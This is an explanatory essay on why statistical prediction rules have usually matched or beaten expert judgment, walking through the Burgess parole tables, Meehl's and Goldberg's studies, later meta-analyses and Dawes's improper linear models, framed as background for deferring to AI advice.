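# Why experts resisted statistical predictors that beat them, and what this implies for deferring to AI

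## What clinical and statistical judgment are

Clinical judgment and statistical prediction are two ways to make a forecast from the facts of a case. In clinical judgment, an expert such as a parole board member, doctor or college admissions officer reads the file and forms a view. In statistical prediction, someone applies a fixed procedure, based on how earlier cases turned out, to the recorded facts. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s, and the fixed procedure has usually matched or beaten the expert. Later meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of many studies, confirmed this. Most professions kept relying on judgment anyway, and their reasons matter again now that people take advice from AI systems that may be more accurate than they are.

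*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison of clinical and statistical judgment back to a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, which the Illinois State Board of Parole published in 1928. Burgess went through the files of 3,000 men on parole, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and recorded 21 factors for each man, such as his offense, age, work record and father's nationality.

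The scoring was simple enough to do by hand. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, explains it with the figures for Joliet prison, where 28.4 percent of the men broke parole. Among those with a record of regular work the rate was 12.2 percent, and among those with no work record it was 44.4 percent. A regular worker therefore got one point for work record and a man without one got nothing. Burgess did the same for the other 20 factors and added up the points, giving every factor equal weight. Then he grouped the men by score and worked out how many in each group had broken parole. Turned from percentages into numbers of men, his results for Joliet look like this:

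| Points | Men in group | Kept parole | Broke parole | Share who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 67 | 1 | 1% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 137 | 3 | 2% |
| 13 | 91 | 83 | 8 | 9% |
| 12 | 106 | 90 | 16 | 15% |
| 11 | 110 | 85 | 25 | 23% |
| 10 | 88 | 58 | 30 | 34% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 161 | 126 | 44% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 28 | 57 | 67% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 6 | 19 | 76% |

Prison psychiatrists had also given their opinion of the men's prospects. The psychologist Paul Meehl set the two sets of forecasts against each other in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, in a passage that *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces. When the psychiatrists predicted success, one was right 85 percent of the time and the other 80 percent, against 76 percent for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, against 69 percent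 for the count. (Meehl's book has two psychiatrists; Grove and Meehl later wrote of three.)

Another advantage for the psychiatrists was that they could mark a man "doubtful" and make no prediction, while the count covered everyone. Grove and Meehl describe the undecided cases as "a sizable fraction", but Meehl writes in his book that the number can't be worked out from Burgess's report.

The Joliet table shows how much skipping hard cases could matter. Predicting failure for every man with six points or fewer is right for 76 of 110 men, or 69 percent, and predicting success for the other 890 is right for 681, or a little over 76 percent. These figures match Meehl's almost exactly, so his comparison probably rests on Joliet alone. If the 287 men in the 7–9 group are set aside as hard cases, the prediction is right for 520 of the other 603 men predicted to succeed, or 86 percent, which is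 better than both psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' small lead in predicting success may therefore have come entirely from declining to make predictions for some men.

### Kinds of data and ways of combining them

In this literature, clinical judgment means combining evidence in one's head without a fixed procedure. A loan officer who evaluates an applicant this way is using clinical judgment, even though he is not a clinician. Mechanical combination means combining data by a fully specified procedure, so that two people who start with the same data must reach the same answer. Grove and Meehl include regression equations, actuarial tables, simple tallies and computer programs. A statistical rule is a mechanical procedure based on recorded outcomes. A points system that a warden invents from his own hunches and applies without exception is mechanical but not statistical. Burgess's count was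 a statistical rule because violation rates determined who got a point.

Meehl's central distinction in 1954 was between the kind of data and the way of combining them. A formula can use impressions as well as numbers, though people tend to assume that interviews require clinical judgment and numbers require statistics. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. A psychiatrist judged each item, and the scale combined the judgments using fixed weights. Burgess's factors were also less objective than they sound. One was "social type", which included categories such as hobo, ne'er-do-well and drunkard. Vold objected that one man could easily fit several, so a second person would probably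 have sorted the files differently.

Judgment can also be clinical no matter how many of its inputs are numbers. In a study of 162 freshmen who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939, counselors used their judgment to predict each student's grades from an aptitude score, high school rank, other tests, an eight-page form and an interview. For the statistical prediction, a clerk put only the aptitude score and high school rank into an equation.

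One of Meehl's examples isolates the combining step better than any of these. Skilled readers of social work files rated a set of fairly complex factors from clients' first interviews. Adding the ratings together gave a crude index that correlated .52 with the clients' later progress in 47 cases not used to build it. The same readers also made overall predictions from the same interviews, but these had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. They evidently noticed things that mattered but combined them poorly.

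An expert who objects that no formula can capture what comes out in an interview may be right about the data, but the objection doesn't apply to how the data are combined. The expert can rate what came out and enter the rating into a formula that weights it by how well it predicts outcomes.

### What makes a comparison fair

Both methods must be tested on the same cases. Otherwise one may do better only because its cases were easier. A "doubtful" category has this effect when it lets the clinician avoid predicting the hard cases. In their own review, Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which the clinician could withhold a prediction and the rule could not. Where the middle category plainly meant "maybe", they kept the study and scored the answer as a point between yes and no.

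The rule must also have no information that the expert lacks. Grove and Meehl accepted studies in which the rule had the same data as the expert or only part of it, and found none in which it had more. In most of these studies the expert had more, which makes an expert's loss easier to interpret than a win. When experts lose despite having more information, the difference in information cannot explain the loss. If they win, they may have combined the evidence better, or they may have known something useful that the rule leaves out, such as a rare and decisive fact (a "broken-leg case"). Burgess's study meets this condition, since the psychiatrists had access to all 21 factors.

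Burgess's count fails the remaining condition, which is that a rule must be tested on new cases. Any rule will fit chance features of the cases used to build it as well as their lasting patterns, so its accuracy usually drops on new ones. The social work index's correlation with progress, for example, fell from .62 in the original cases to .52 in new ones. Burgess scored his count on the same men whose records he had used to set the points, so Meehl called the results "postdiction".

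Grove and Meehl thought the problem was negligible here because the sample was large, the list of factors was settled beforehand and no weights were tuned. They also wrote that expert opinion had decided which factors were favorable. But according to Vold's worked example and *Parole Prediction*, Schuessler's 1955 review of the first three decades of this research, the points came from the men's own violation rates. Even so, the problem was probably slight, given 1,000 men per prison and equal weights.

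Predicting for later years turned out to be harder than predicting for a new sample from the same years. Schuessler describes a table built on 5,683 men released from federal prison in the year to June 1934. Their violation rates rose steadily from the best scores to the worst. Among 2,838 men released in the following six months, the pattern was erratic and quite possibly due to chance.

### Measuring accuracy

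The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of predictions that come true. With the cutoff at six points, Burgess's count correctly predicts the outcome for 757 of the 1,000 Joliet men, a hit rate of 76 percent. But about 715 of the men kept their parole, so predicting success for all of them would have had a hit rate of 72 percent. Compared with that blanket prediction, the count reduces errors from 285 to 243, or by 15 percent. This was typical of the field. In a survey of 22 published parole tables that Schuessler cites, the average reduction, measured the same way, was 16 percent.

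Correlation with the outcome measures how closely predictions and results rise and fall together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Among the male Minnesota freshmen, the counselors' predictions correlated .35 with actual grades, and those from the clerk's equation correlated .45. Among the women, the figures were .69 and .70. Grove and Meehl treat a rise in correlation from .50 to .57 as equivalent to a rise in hit rate from 50 to 60 percent.

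Forecasts stated as probabilities need a different measure, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Giving each Joliet man the violation rate of his score group would have produced a Brier score of 0.158, compared with 0.204 for giving every man the prison-wide rate.

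Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If 100 men each have a stated risk of 30 percent, about 30 of them should break parole. A rule can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Schuessler reports that a researcher compared a 1938 Illinois table with the outcomes of 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. Violation rates were about 13 percent below the table's figures on average, and they were lower at every score level. A board that trusted the table would have expected too many violations, even among the men with the best scores. Another researcher later showed that updating the table each year with recent outcomes could make its rates reasonably accurate again.

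### Predicting and deciding

Even with a perfectly calibrated table, a parole board must judge how bad each kind of mistake is before it can decide whom to release. Suppose its members think one violation is three times as bad as keeping a man in prison who would not have violated parole. They should then release only men whose risk of violation is below one in four, which at Joliet means those with 11 points or more. If they think the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit rises to one in two, and they should release another 375 men based on the same predictions.

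Illinois began using such tables in 1933, but Burgess (1936) wrote in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* that board members still had to use their own judgment. They also had a psychiatrist's report, the arrangements for a job and a home, and a hearing with the prisoner, and they had to consider public feeling. Parole officers received the risk figures too, and Burgess described their job as "preventing the prediction of failure from becoming an actuality".

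This makes the predictions harder to score later, because acting on a prediction may help make it false. At one institution, violations among more than 1,000 men were 24.4 percent below the table's prediction. Burgess credited careful selection by the board and better supervision. But violation rates might have been falling anyway, in which case the table was out of date, and we cannot tell from the totals alone which explanation is right.

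A risk figure also does not settle what anyone should do about the risk. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, argue that the early parole tables grew out of a belief that some people are born criminals and that the state should confine them indefinitely. In their account, Burgess's categories and language reflected that belief. They point out that a risk of 45 percent may reflect a man's character or his circumstances, and that the number is the same either way. The sensible response depends on the cause, since someone likely to steal food because he is starving needs food more than imprisonment. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, which is about how the prediction is used. But the objection is not evidence that a parole board forecasts any better unaided, and Stevenson and Cox do not claim that it does.

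Illinois used Burgess's tool for decades, but Schuessler found that by 1955 no other state had arranged to collect such data and use them regularly in choosing men for parole. He attributed this to political, legal, economic and ideological circumstances, and added that the tables had not greatly reduced the uncertainty about any one man. Both explanations are relevant to the wider history, which raises two questions. Why did professional practice change so little despite evidence that statistical rules matched or beat expert judgment, and how much of the resistance was reasonable? And what does this history imply for people who now receive advice from AI systems that may be more accurate than they are?

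## How often statistical rules have matched or beaten experts

After Burgess, other researchers ran their own tests, and by 1954 Meehl could draw on about 20 comparisons. According to Grove and Meehl, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one. Meehl's book had counted one study as a win for the clinicians, but that study overstated its result and should have counted as a tie.

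### Grades, shock therapy and personality profiles

In the Minnesota study of freshman grades that the psychologist Theodore Sarbin published in 1943, the counselors had far more information than the two numbers in the clerk's equation. They interviewed each student and also had a vocational interest test, a personality inventory and answers about siblings, hobbies, books at home and whether there was a quiet place to study.

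The equation and the counselors predicted the 89 women's grades equally well, but the equation explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in the 73 men's grades. Grove and Meehl call the men's difference significant, but with so few men it is hard to distinguish from chance unless the counselors' predictions correlated at about .9 with the equation's. It is safer to conclude that the interviews and extra tests gave the counselors no visible advantage over the equation.

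The gap was much wider in Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy, which used a 30-item scale to combine psychiatrists' ratings of each patient. Wittman set the weights by judgment, based on each item's importance in earlier studies, so chance features of these patients could not inflate the scale's accuracy. The hospital's psychiatrists gave their own prognosis at a conference before treatment. After treatment, staff met and placed each patient in one of five categories, from "unimproved" to "remission".

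Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81 percent of the time and the psychiatrists about 45 percent. For patients who went into remission, the scale was right 90 percent of the time and the psychiatrists 52 percent. Both methods did worst with patients who improved slightly, at 46 and 34 percent. Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier prognoses influenced how the staff judged the results, which would have raised the psychiatrists' score. Few later studies found a gap nearly as large.

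*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes a task that should have suited experts better. Meehl had collected the scores of 861 psychiatric patients, from seven hospitals and clinics, on a long questionnaire called the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). All the patients had been clearly diagnosed, 47 percent as psychotic and the rest as neurotic, and the task was to tell which was which from their scores. Meehl chose it because psychologists believed that the meaning of one MMPI score depended on the patient's other scores. If so, adding scores together should have been a poor substitute for an expert's reading.

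Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg's rule added three of the profile's scores and subtracted two others. The average judge classified 62 percent of the patients correctly, the best judge 67 percent and the rule 70 percent. Calling every patient neurotic would have been right 53 percent of the time, and the rule improved on that by almost twice as much as the average judge did.

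The results varied a good deal between the seven settings. The table gives correlations with the diagnosis. Asterisks mark the settings free of "contamination", where the people who made the diagnosis had not relied on the MMPI profile.

| Setting | Patients | Average judge | Best judge | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | .43 | .56 | .39 |
| B* | 77 | .16 | .32 | .45 |
| C | 103 | .26 | .45 | .42 |
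| D* | 42 | .15 | .43 | .46 |
| E* | 181 | .20 | .34 | .27 |
| F | 166 | .20 | .33 | .42 |
| G | 200 | .43 | .55 | .56 |
| All | 861 | .28 | .39 | .44 |

The average judge beat the rule only in setting A. The best judge beat it in three settings, but this was a different person each time, and nobody could have identified them in advance. Averaging all 29 judges' ratings gave an overall correlation of .35, which was higher than a typical judge's but lower than the rule's.

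Contamination probably helped the judges more than the rule. If a hospital's staff had read the profile before making the diagnosis, a judge who read it the same way would tend to agree with them. The average judge did best in settings A and G, which both lack an asterisk, and did poorly in all three clean settings. But Goldberg tried a very large number of formulas, so focusing on one of the best somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, though with 861 patients luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between .44 and .28.

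One possible explanation for the judges' lower accuracy was that clinicians rarely learn whether their diagnoses were right. Dawes, Faust and Meehl described a test of this in *Science* in 1989. Judges received packets of 300 more profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back of each, so they could check each answer immediately. Some made as many as 4,000 practice judgments, but none of the judges matched the rule's 70 percent accuracy.

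### Pooling the studies

Single studies can mislead, especially when someone has selected them, so Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled every suitable study they could find for *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. To qualify, a study had to be in English, date from the 1920s or later, concern human health or behavior, and report results for at least one human judgment and one mechanical procedure. They found 136, on subjects including medical diagnosis, parole violation, success in training and business bankruptcy.

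The studies contained 617 comparisons because many of them tested several formulas or several groups of judges. Grove and colleagues used the median difference within each study as its result, so a study that tested dozens of formulas counted only once, and one formula that did well by chance could not decide its result.

Some studies reported hit rates and others correlations, so the team converted both to a common scale. They used an arcsine transformation for hit rates and Fisher's *z* for correlations, which is ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) for a correlation *r*. They counted a study as a win for one method only if the two methods differed by at least 0.1 on this scale, which is the difference between hit rates of 50 and 60 percent, or between correlations of .50 and .57.

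Near the top of the range, a lead of less than ten percentage points can be enough, such as 88 percent against 80, or 96 against 90. Grove and Meehl admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they wanted to count only differences that might matter in practice.

By this criterion, 64 studies favored the mechanical method, 64 were near ties and 8 favored the clinician. Sarbin's correlations show how strict the criterion is. The equation led by 0.12 on the common scale for the men and by 0.02 for the women. The median is 0.07, so on those figures the study as a whole is a near tie. Goldberg's rule led the average judge by 0.18, which counts as a clear win.

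The 64–64–8 split, now the standard summary of this research, comes from one of several analyses. Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of studies, and clinical prediction in 6 to 16 percent. The 64–64–8 split uses the figures most favorable to mechanical prediction, 47 percent (64 of 136 studies) and 6 percent (8 of 136). With the least favorable figures, mechanical prediction would win about twice as often as clinical prediction, compared with eight times as often in the standard summary. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate.

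In 2006 Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues published a narrower meta-analysis with a similar result. It covered 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners, with 92 comparisons from 67 studies. They found a small overall advantage for statistical methods. Among the 48 comparisons that met their strictest standards, statistical prediction was 13 percent more accurate. Many of the same studies qualified for both reviews, so the second confirms the first less strongly than a review of separate studies would.

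### How to count a tie

Before these meta-analyses, reviewers had classified about three fifths of the studies as wins for the statistical method and two fifths as ties. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count the ties as wins for the statistical method too, because it usually costs less. If a clerk with an equation predicts grades as well as a counselor with an interview and many tests, a college that only wants the prediction should use the clerk. Counted this way, the statistical method wins in 128 of the 136 studies, or 94 percent.

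This is reasonable as advice to someone choosing a method, provided that the rule takes less work than expert judgment, which isn't always true. Wittman's scale saved little expert time, since psychiatrists still had to examine each patient and rate 30 items. A rule can also need fresh outcome data to stay accurate, as the Illinois parole board's table did. And a doctor who has to examine a patient anyway to treat them can give a prognosis with almost no extra work.

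Almost half the studies, though, found no difference large enough to count, so it is wrong to say that the rule was more accurate 94 percent of the time. The ties still undermine the case for consulting an expert for the forecast itself. The clinicians usually had more information than the rule, so even a tie means that the extra information and effort did not produce a noticeably better prediction.

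### Hiring and admissions

Employers and universities make millions of these predictions, mostly by discussion and judgment. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies with 25 samples of workers or students. The experts generally knew the job and the organization well. As in the larger review, the formula never had information that the experts lacked.

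A formula fitted to one group of applicants is less accurate on new ones, and Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this loss in two ways. The more generous estimate assumes the employer keeps refining the formula's weights until they are as good as possible. The stricter one assumes the employer fits the weights once and reuses them. The true accuracy of a working system should be somewhere between the two.

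| Outcome | Samples | Formula (generous) | Formula (strict) | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

For job performance, the authors describe the formula's advantage as an improvement of more than 50 percent. That holds for the generous estimate, since .44 is 57 percent higher than .28. On the strict estimate the improvement is 43 percent, which is still large for a change that requires no new information about the applicants. For advancement and the other academic outcomes, the formula has no advantage on the strict estimate, but experts do not outperform it on any of the five outcomes.

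Before any correction, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings correlated .74 with success and the formula .54. The faculty had a measure of the students' achievement that the formula did not use. With only 38 students, chance could also have had a large effect on the result.

In six of the 25 samples, the formula and the experts were scored on different numbers of people, so these comparisons fall short of the standard that both methods should face the same cases. In one of the six, the figures for the two methods come from separate earlier meta-analyses, and Kuncel and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may not have had all the information used in the formula. The samples with matching numbers also favor the formula. In a 1969 study of 94 managers, for instance, the formula correlated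 .62 with later advancement, while the assessors' ratings correlated .37.

### Experience, interviews and extra information

Inexperienced or poorly trained judges do not seem to explain these results. The judges in the 136 studies had anywhere from no experience to many years of it, and their education ranged from high school to a medical specialty. Grove and Meehl found that experience made little or no difference to how clinicians did relative to the rule, and that years of professional training made no real difference either.

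Experience may still help a little. In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, Spengler, White and colleagues (2009) pooled 75 studies of clinicians' accuracy and found that more experienced clinicians were more accurate by about an eighth of a standard deviation. This contradicts the common claim that experience adds nothing, but it does little to support the experts' case against the rule. The gain is small compared with the differences among Goldberg's 29 judges, whose correlations with the diagnosis ran from .14 to .39.

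Interviews seem to have put experts at a greater disadvantage. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to statistical rules when the evidence included a clinical interview. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania that shows how little an interview can add. An interviewer who had read the staff reports met each inmate, rated the risks and made a recommendation. The parole board followed the recommendation in all but one of 743 cases and released about 85 percent of the inmates.

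Around a quarter of those released failed on parole within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and the largest correlation was .06. A model based on the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of .22. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, the interviewers' ratings of "assaultive potential" did correlate .27 with how serious the crime was, but whether the person had ever used heroin correlated .45.

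The comparison is a little unfair to the interviewers, because most of the people they thought too dangerous to release stayed in prison and never entered the follow-up. Only 15 percent were refused release, however, so this probably doesn't understate the interviewers' skill by much. The model beat the interviewers but was also weak. Its correlation of .22 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in outcomes, too little to predict any one inmate's outcome with much confidence.

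Other kinds of additional information have not reliably helped experts either. Faust (1989), in *Data integration in legal evaluations*, concluded from the research that more data does not necessarily make a judge more accurate. The psychologist Robyn Dawes studied graduate admissions at the University of Oregon and found that even a single number, such as an applicant's grade average, predicted success better than the admissions committee did with the full file.

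Dawes also worked out a cutoff on grades and test scores that would have screened out 55 percent of the applicants the committee went on to reject and none of those it accepted. The following year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cutoff, but he included everyone below it who seemed to have a particular strength that the numbers missed. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. Dawes and colleagues explain that for every such applicant there was another above the cutoff with a comparable strength. Reading these applicants' files in full therefore made no difference to the committee's decisions, though the trial did not test whether the rejected applicants would have done well.

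### How far the generalization holds

The 136 studies cover only tasks where someone had recorded the outcomes and the facts of a case could go into a formula, so they are not a random sample of professional work. The figures of 47 and 94 percent therefore describe the tasks that researchers chose to study, and are not the probabilities that a rule will beat or match experts in a new field.

The effect of study selection is harder to judge. Grove and colleagues included only published work, and Kuncel and colleagues allow that unpublished results may be missing from theirs. Nobody can say with confidence which method the missing studies would favor. Grove and Meehl also left out studies that reported only that the two methods "did not differ significantly", because they needed actual accuracy figures. This probably removed ties, so adding those studies back would lower the share of comparisons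 the rule won without reversing any of its wins.

Poor outcome measures are a more general problem. Supervisors' ratings are an inconsistent guide to how well someone does a job, and criminal records miss most crimes. Random errors of this kind lower both methods' scores and bring them closer together. In an example from Kuncel and colleagues, correlations of .25 and .30 with an outcome measure whose reliability is .60 would rise to .32 and .39 with a perfect measure. Some of the near ties may therefore hide real differences, and these probably mostly favor the rule, since the known differences do.

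Systematic errors are more serious than random ones because they can favor one side. When the outcome is another expert's opinion, as it was in both Wittman's and Goldberg's studies, a prediction that agrees with that opinion counts as correct even if the opinion is wrong. This bias probably favored the clinicians in those two studies, but it won't everywhere. If a hospital diagnosed patients partly by a fixed scoring scheme, for example, a similar formula would be marked correct for reproducing the scheme's results.

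Grove and Meehl looked for something in common among the eight studies that clinicians won, hoping to find an area in which experts excel, but the studies were not concentrated in one subject or profession. They attribute these wins to a mixture of luck and the additional information that clinicians usually had. Luck alone cannot explain the overall pattern, because if the two methods were equally good, the wins should have split about evenly, but statistical rules won 64 studies and clinicians won 8.

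Grove and Meehl acknowledge that someone who favors expert judgment could read the eight studies as evidence that experts do better in a few areas. They reject this reading partly because theory and other research on judgment had already led them to expect a formula to win. A reader without that expectation can be less certain. Eight scattered studies are too few to reveal anything but a strong pattern, so failing to find an area where experts do better is only modest evidence that none exists.

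Medicine is the most likely place to find a case where experts beat a formula. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which a scoring system for intensive care predicted less accurately than a specialist who had taken the patient's history and done a physical examination. In another study from the same year, doctors who saw their patients made better diagnoses than a formula based on Bayes' theorem, which updates the probability of a disease as each finding comes in. In both cases, the doctors may have done better because they noticed something at the bedside that the formula wasn't given, not because they combined the information better. A later version of the intensive care system was better than doctors at predicting who would survive to leave the hospital.

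In medicine a single accuracy figure can also hide a trade-off. A diagnostic rule may catch more cases of a disease than doctors do but raise more false alarms. As with parole, whether the rule is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl's 1989 article allowed for a different kind of exception, when a prediction follows from a well-tested theory. A doctor who understands how a drug acts on the kidneys may be able to predict its effect on a patient whose combination of illnesses appears in no data set. The 136 studies provide little evidence about such predictions, because researchers need enough similar past cases to build a statistical rule to compare with the doctor.

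## Why simple rules are more accurate than the experts

Few experts in these studies had a theory good enough to replace a table of past cases. Grove and Meehl write that predicting from theory requires a fairly complete and well-supported theory, access to the facts it calls for, and accurate ways to measure them. They write that no social science meets any of these conditions. A counselor who reasons from a theory of a student's character also has to guess at illnesses, money troubles and other events nobody can foresee. A formula based on past grades doesn't require these guesses, because the grades already reflect the average effect of such events.

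Without a strong theory, an expert has to weigh and combine the facts informally, while a rule does this by arithmetic. Grove and Meehl compare the expert's task to a supermarket checkout, where nobody would want the clerk to look over the groceries and guess the total.

### Inconsistent judgment

As Goldberg put it, a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness, illness and distractions affect his work, so he may rate the same profile differently on two occasions. These differences have nothing to do with the patient, so they can only make his predictions less accurate.

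A researcher can remove the inconsistencies in an expert's judgments by building a model of the expert. The expert makes predictions for a set of cases, and the researcher uses regression, a statistical method, to estimate the weights on each fact that best reproduce those predictions. The resulting formula imitates the expert's opinions, and the researcher can build it without knowing how the cases turned out. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes this as a way to apply an expert's rules consistently, and reports that it improved companies' production decisions in three studies. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea back to at least 1923, when Henry Wallace, later the US vice president, proposed using such models to learn "what is on the corn judge's mind".

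An imitation of an expert might seem bound to do worse than the expert. The lens model, which treats the recorded facts (or "cues") as a lens through which the judge views an outcome he can't see directly, shows why it often does better. Its equation is:

Judge's accuracy = *G* × *Re* × *Rs* + *C* × √(1 − *Re*²) × √(1 − *Rs*²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes. The other terms are correlations too:

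- *Re* is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes (the *e* stands for environment).
- *Rs* is how well a weighted sum of the same cues reproduces the judge's predictions (the *s* stands for subject).
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of these two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's weights work much like the best ones.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, in the outcomes and in the judge's predictions. It is above zero when the judge picks up something valid that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of scores.

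A model of the judge is a weighted sum, so its *Rs* is 1. The second half of the equation is then zero, so the model's accuracy is *G* × *Re*.

Suppose that *G* is .8, *Re* is .6, *Rs* is .75 and *C* is zero. The judge's accuracy is .8 × .6 × .75, or .36, and the model's is .8 × .6, or .48. The best weighted sum would reach .60. Poor weighting therefore lowers the judge's accuracy by .12, and inconsistency lowers it by another .12. To match the model, the judge would need a *C* of about .23, which means noticing a good deal that the weighted sum leaves out.

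Goldberg tested this on the 29 psychologists who had rated 861 MMPI profiles. His averages can be set beside the example:

| | Example | Goldberg's judges |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | .80 | .68 |
| *Re* | .60 | .46 |
| *Rs* | .75 | .77 |
| *C* | 0 | .08 |
| Judge's accuracy | .36 | .28 |
| Model's accuracy | .48 | .31 |

Of the 29 psychologists, 25 were less accurate than their own models, and none beat his model by much. Grove and Meehl's claim that every model won is true only for setting G. The models usually won on new cases too. Even when Goldberg built them from just 86 profiles and tested them on the other 775, they did better than the psychologists in 72 percent of comparisons.

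But the average gain was only .03, a quarter of the gain in the example. One reason is that the models had less accuracy to recover. The psychologists' weights were worse than in the example and the diagnoses were harder to predict, so inconsistency lowered their accuracy by about .07. The other reason is that *C* was above zero. The psychologists noticed something useful that a weighted sum leaves out, which added about .045 to their accuracy, and the models lost it. In setting E, where *C* averaged .19, the typical judge was more accurate than his model, by .20 to .13. The psychologists therefore had some basis for believing that patterns of scores matter, but in most settings they gained less accuracy from seeing patterns than they lost through inconsistency.

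Averaging several people's judgments also cancels out random swings. The pooled ratings of all 29 psychologists were more accurate than either the typical psychologist or the typical model. Their correlation with the diagnosis was .35, compared with .33 for a model of the pooled ratings. Pooling improved accuracy more than modeling did, but it requires every psychologist to read every profile.

Other studies also point to a small gain. Camerer's *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) concluded that models improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Kaufmann and Wittmann's meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), also found that models did better than the judges and were more successful when the outcome was objective. The gain may be somewhat larger than it looks, because *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies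 in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* found that studies understate it when they don't correct for flaws such as measurement error.

The only published exception that Dawes knew of in 1979 was a study of 43 loan officers, who predicted which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74 percent of the firms on average, and their models about 72 percent. When Goldberg rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, 72 percent of the models beat their loan officers. Whether the experts or their models won depended on how the researcher scaled the ratios. Ranking the firms by their ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80 percent of the time.

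### Poor weighting, and why rough weights are enough

Consistency doesn't help a judge who weighs the evidence badly. The psychologists in Goldberg's study whose ratings a weighted sum matched most closely were no more accurate than the rest.

Good weights are hard to find by intuition. Dawes gives the example of two applicants to graduate school, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other with 680 and 3.7. Most people would agree that strength in one measure should make up for weakness in the other, but the right trade-off isn't obvious. Test scores for serious applicants ran from about 500 to 800 and grades from about 3.0 to 4.0, so the first applicant's lead of 70 points is 23 percent of the range, while the second applicant's lead of 0.4 is 40 percent. If the two measures deserve equal weight, the second applicant is ahead. A committee member who doesn't know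 the ranges, or how well either measure predicts success, has little chance of weighting them correctly by intuition.

Dawes calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights come from a method that makes the predictions as accurate as possible, as in regression. Any other weighted sum is "improper", whether its weights are chosen by intuition, derived from a model of a judge, all set equal or even picked at random.

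Improper formulas can be very crude. In a study of 42 couples in Missouri, one partner recorded how often they made love and how often they argued. Subtracting the second number from the first classified 40 of the couples correctly as happy or unhappy. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, and only two of the 30 happy ones did.

In a more demanding test, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan made 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of five prediction tasks. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favor. They also standardized the cues, putting them on a common scale so that a score in the hundreds wouldn't outweigh a grade average of three or four. The table gives the correlations with the outcome.

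| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

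If models of judges did well because they captured how much each fact matters, they should have beaten formulas with random weights. They clearly did so in only one of five tasks, a laboratory exercise in which people learned to estimate values that the experimenters had assigned to ellipses. In the other four, random weights did about as well or better. The experts' useful knowledge seems to have been which facts to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, and any consistent formula could use that knowledge.

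The judges look worst at predicting faculty ratings, but this is also the weakest comparison, because Dawes could match the admissions committee's opinions with later ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

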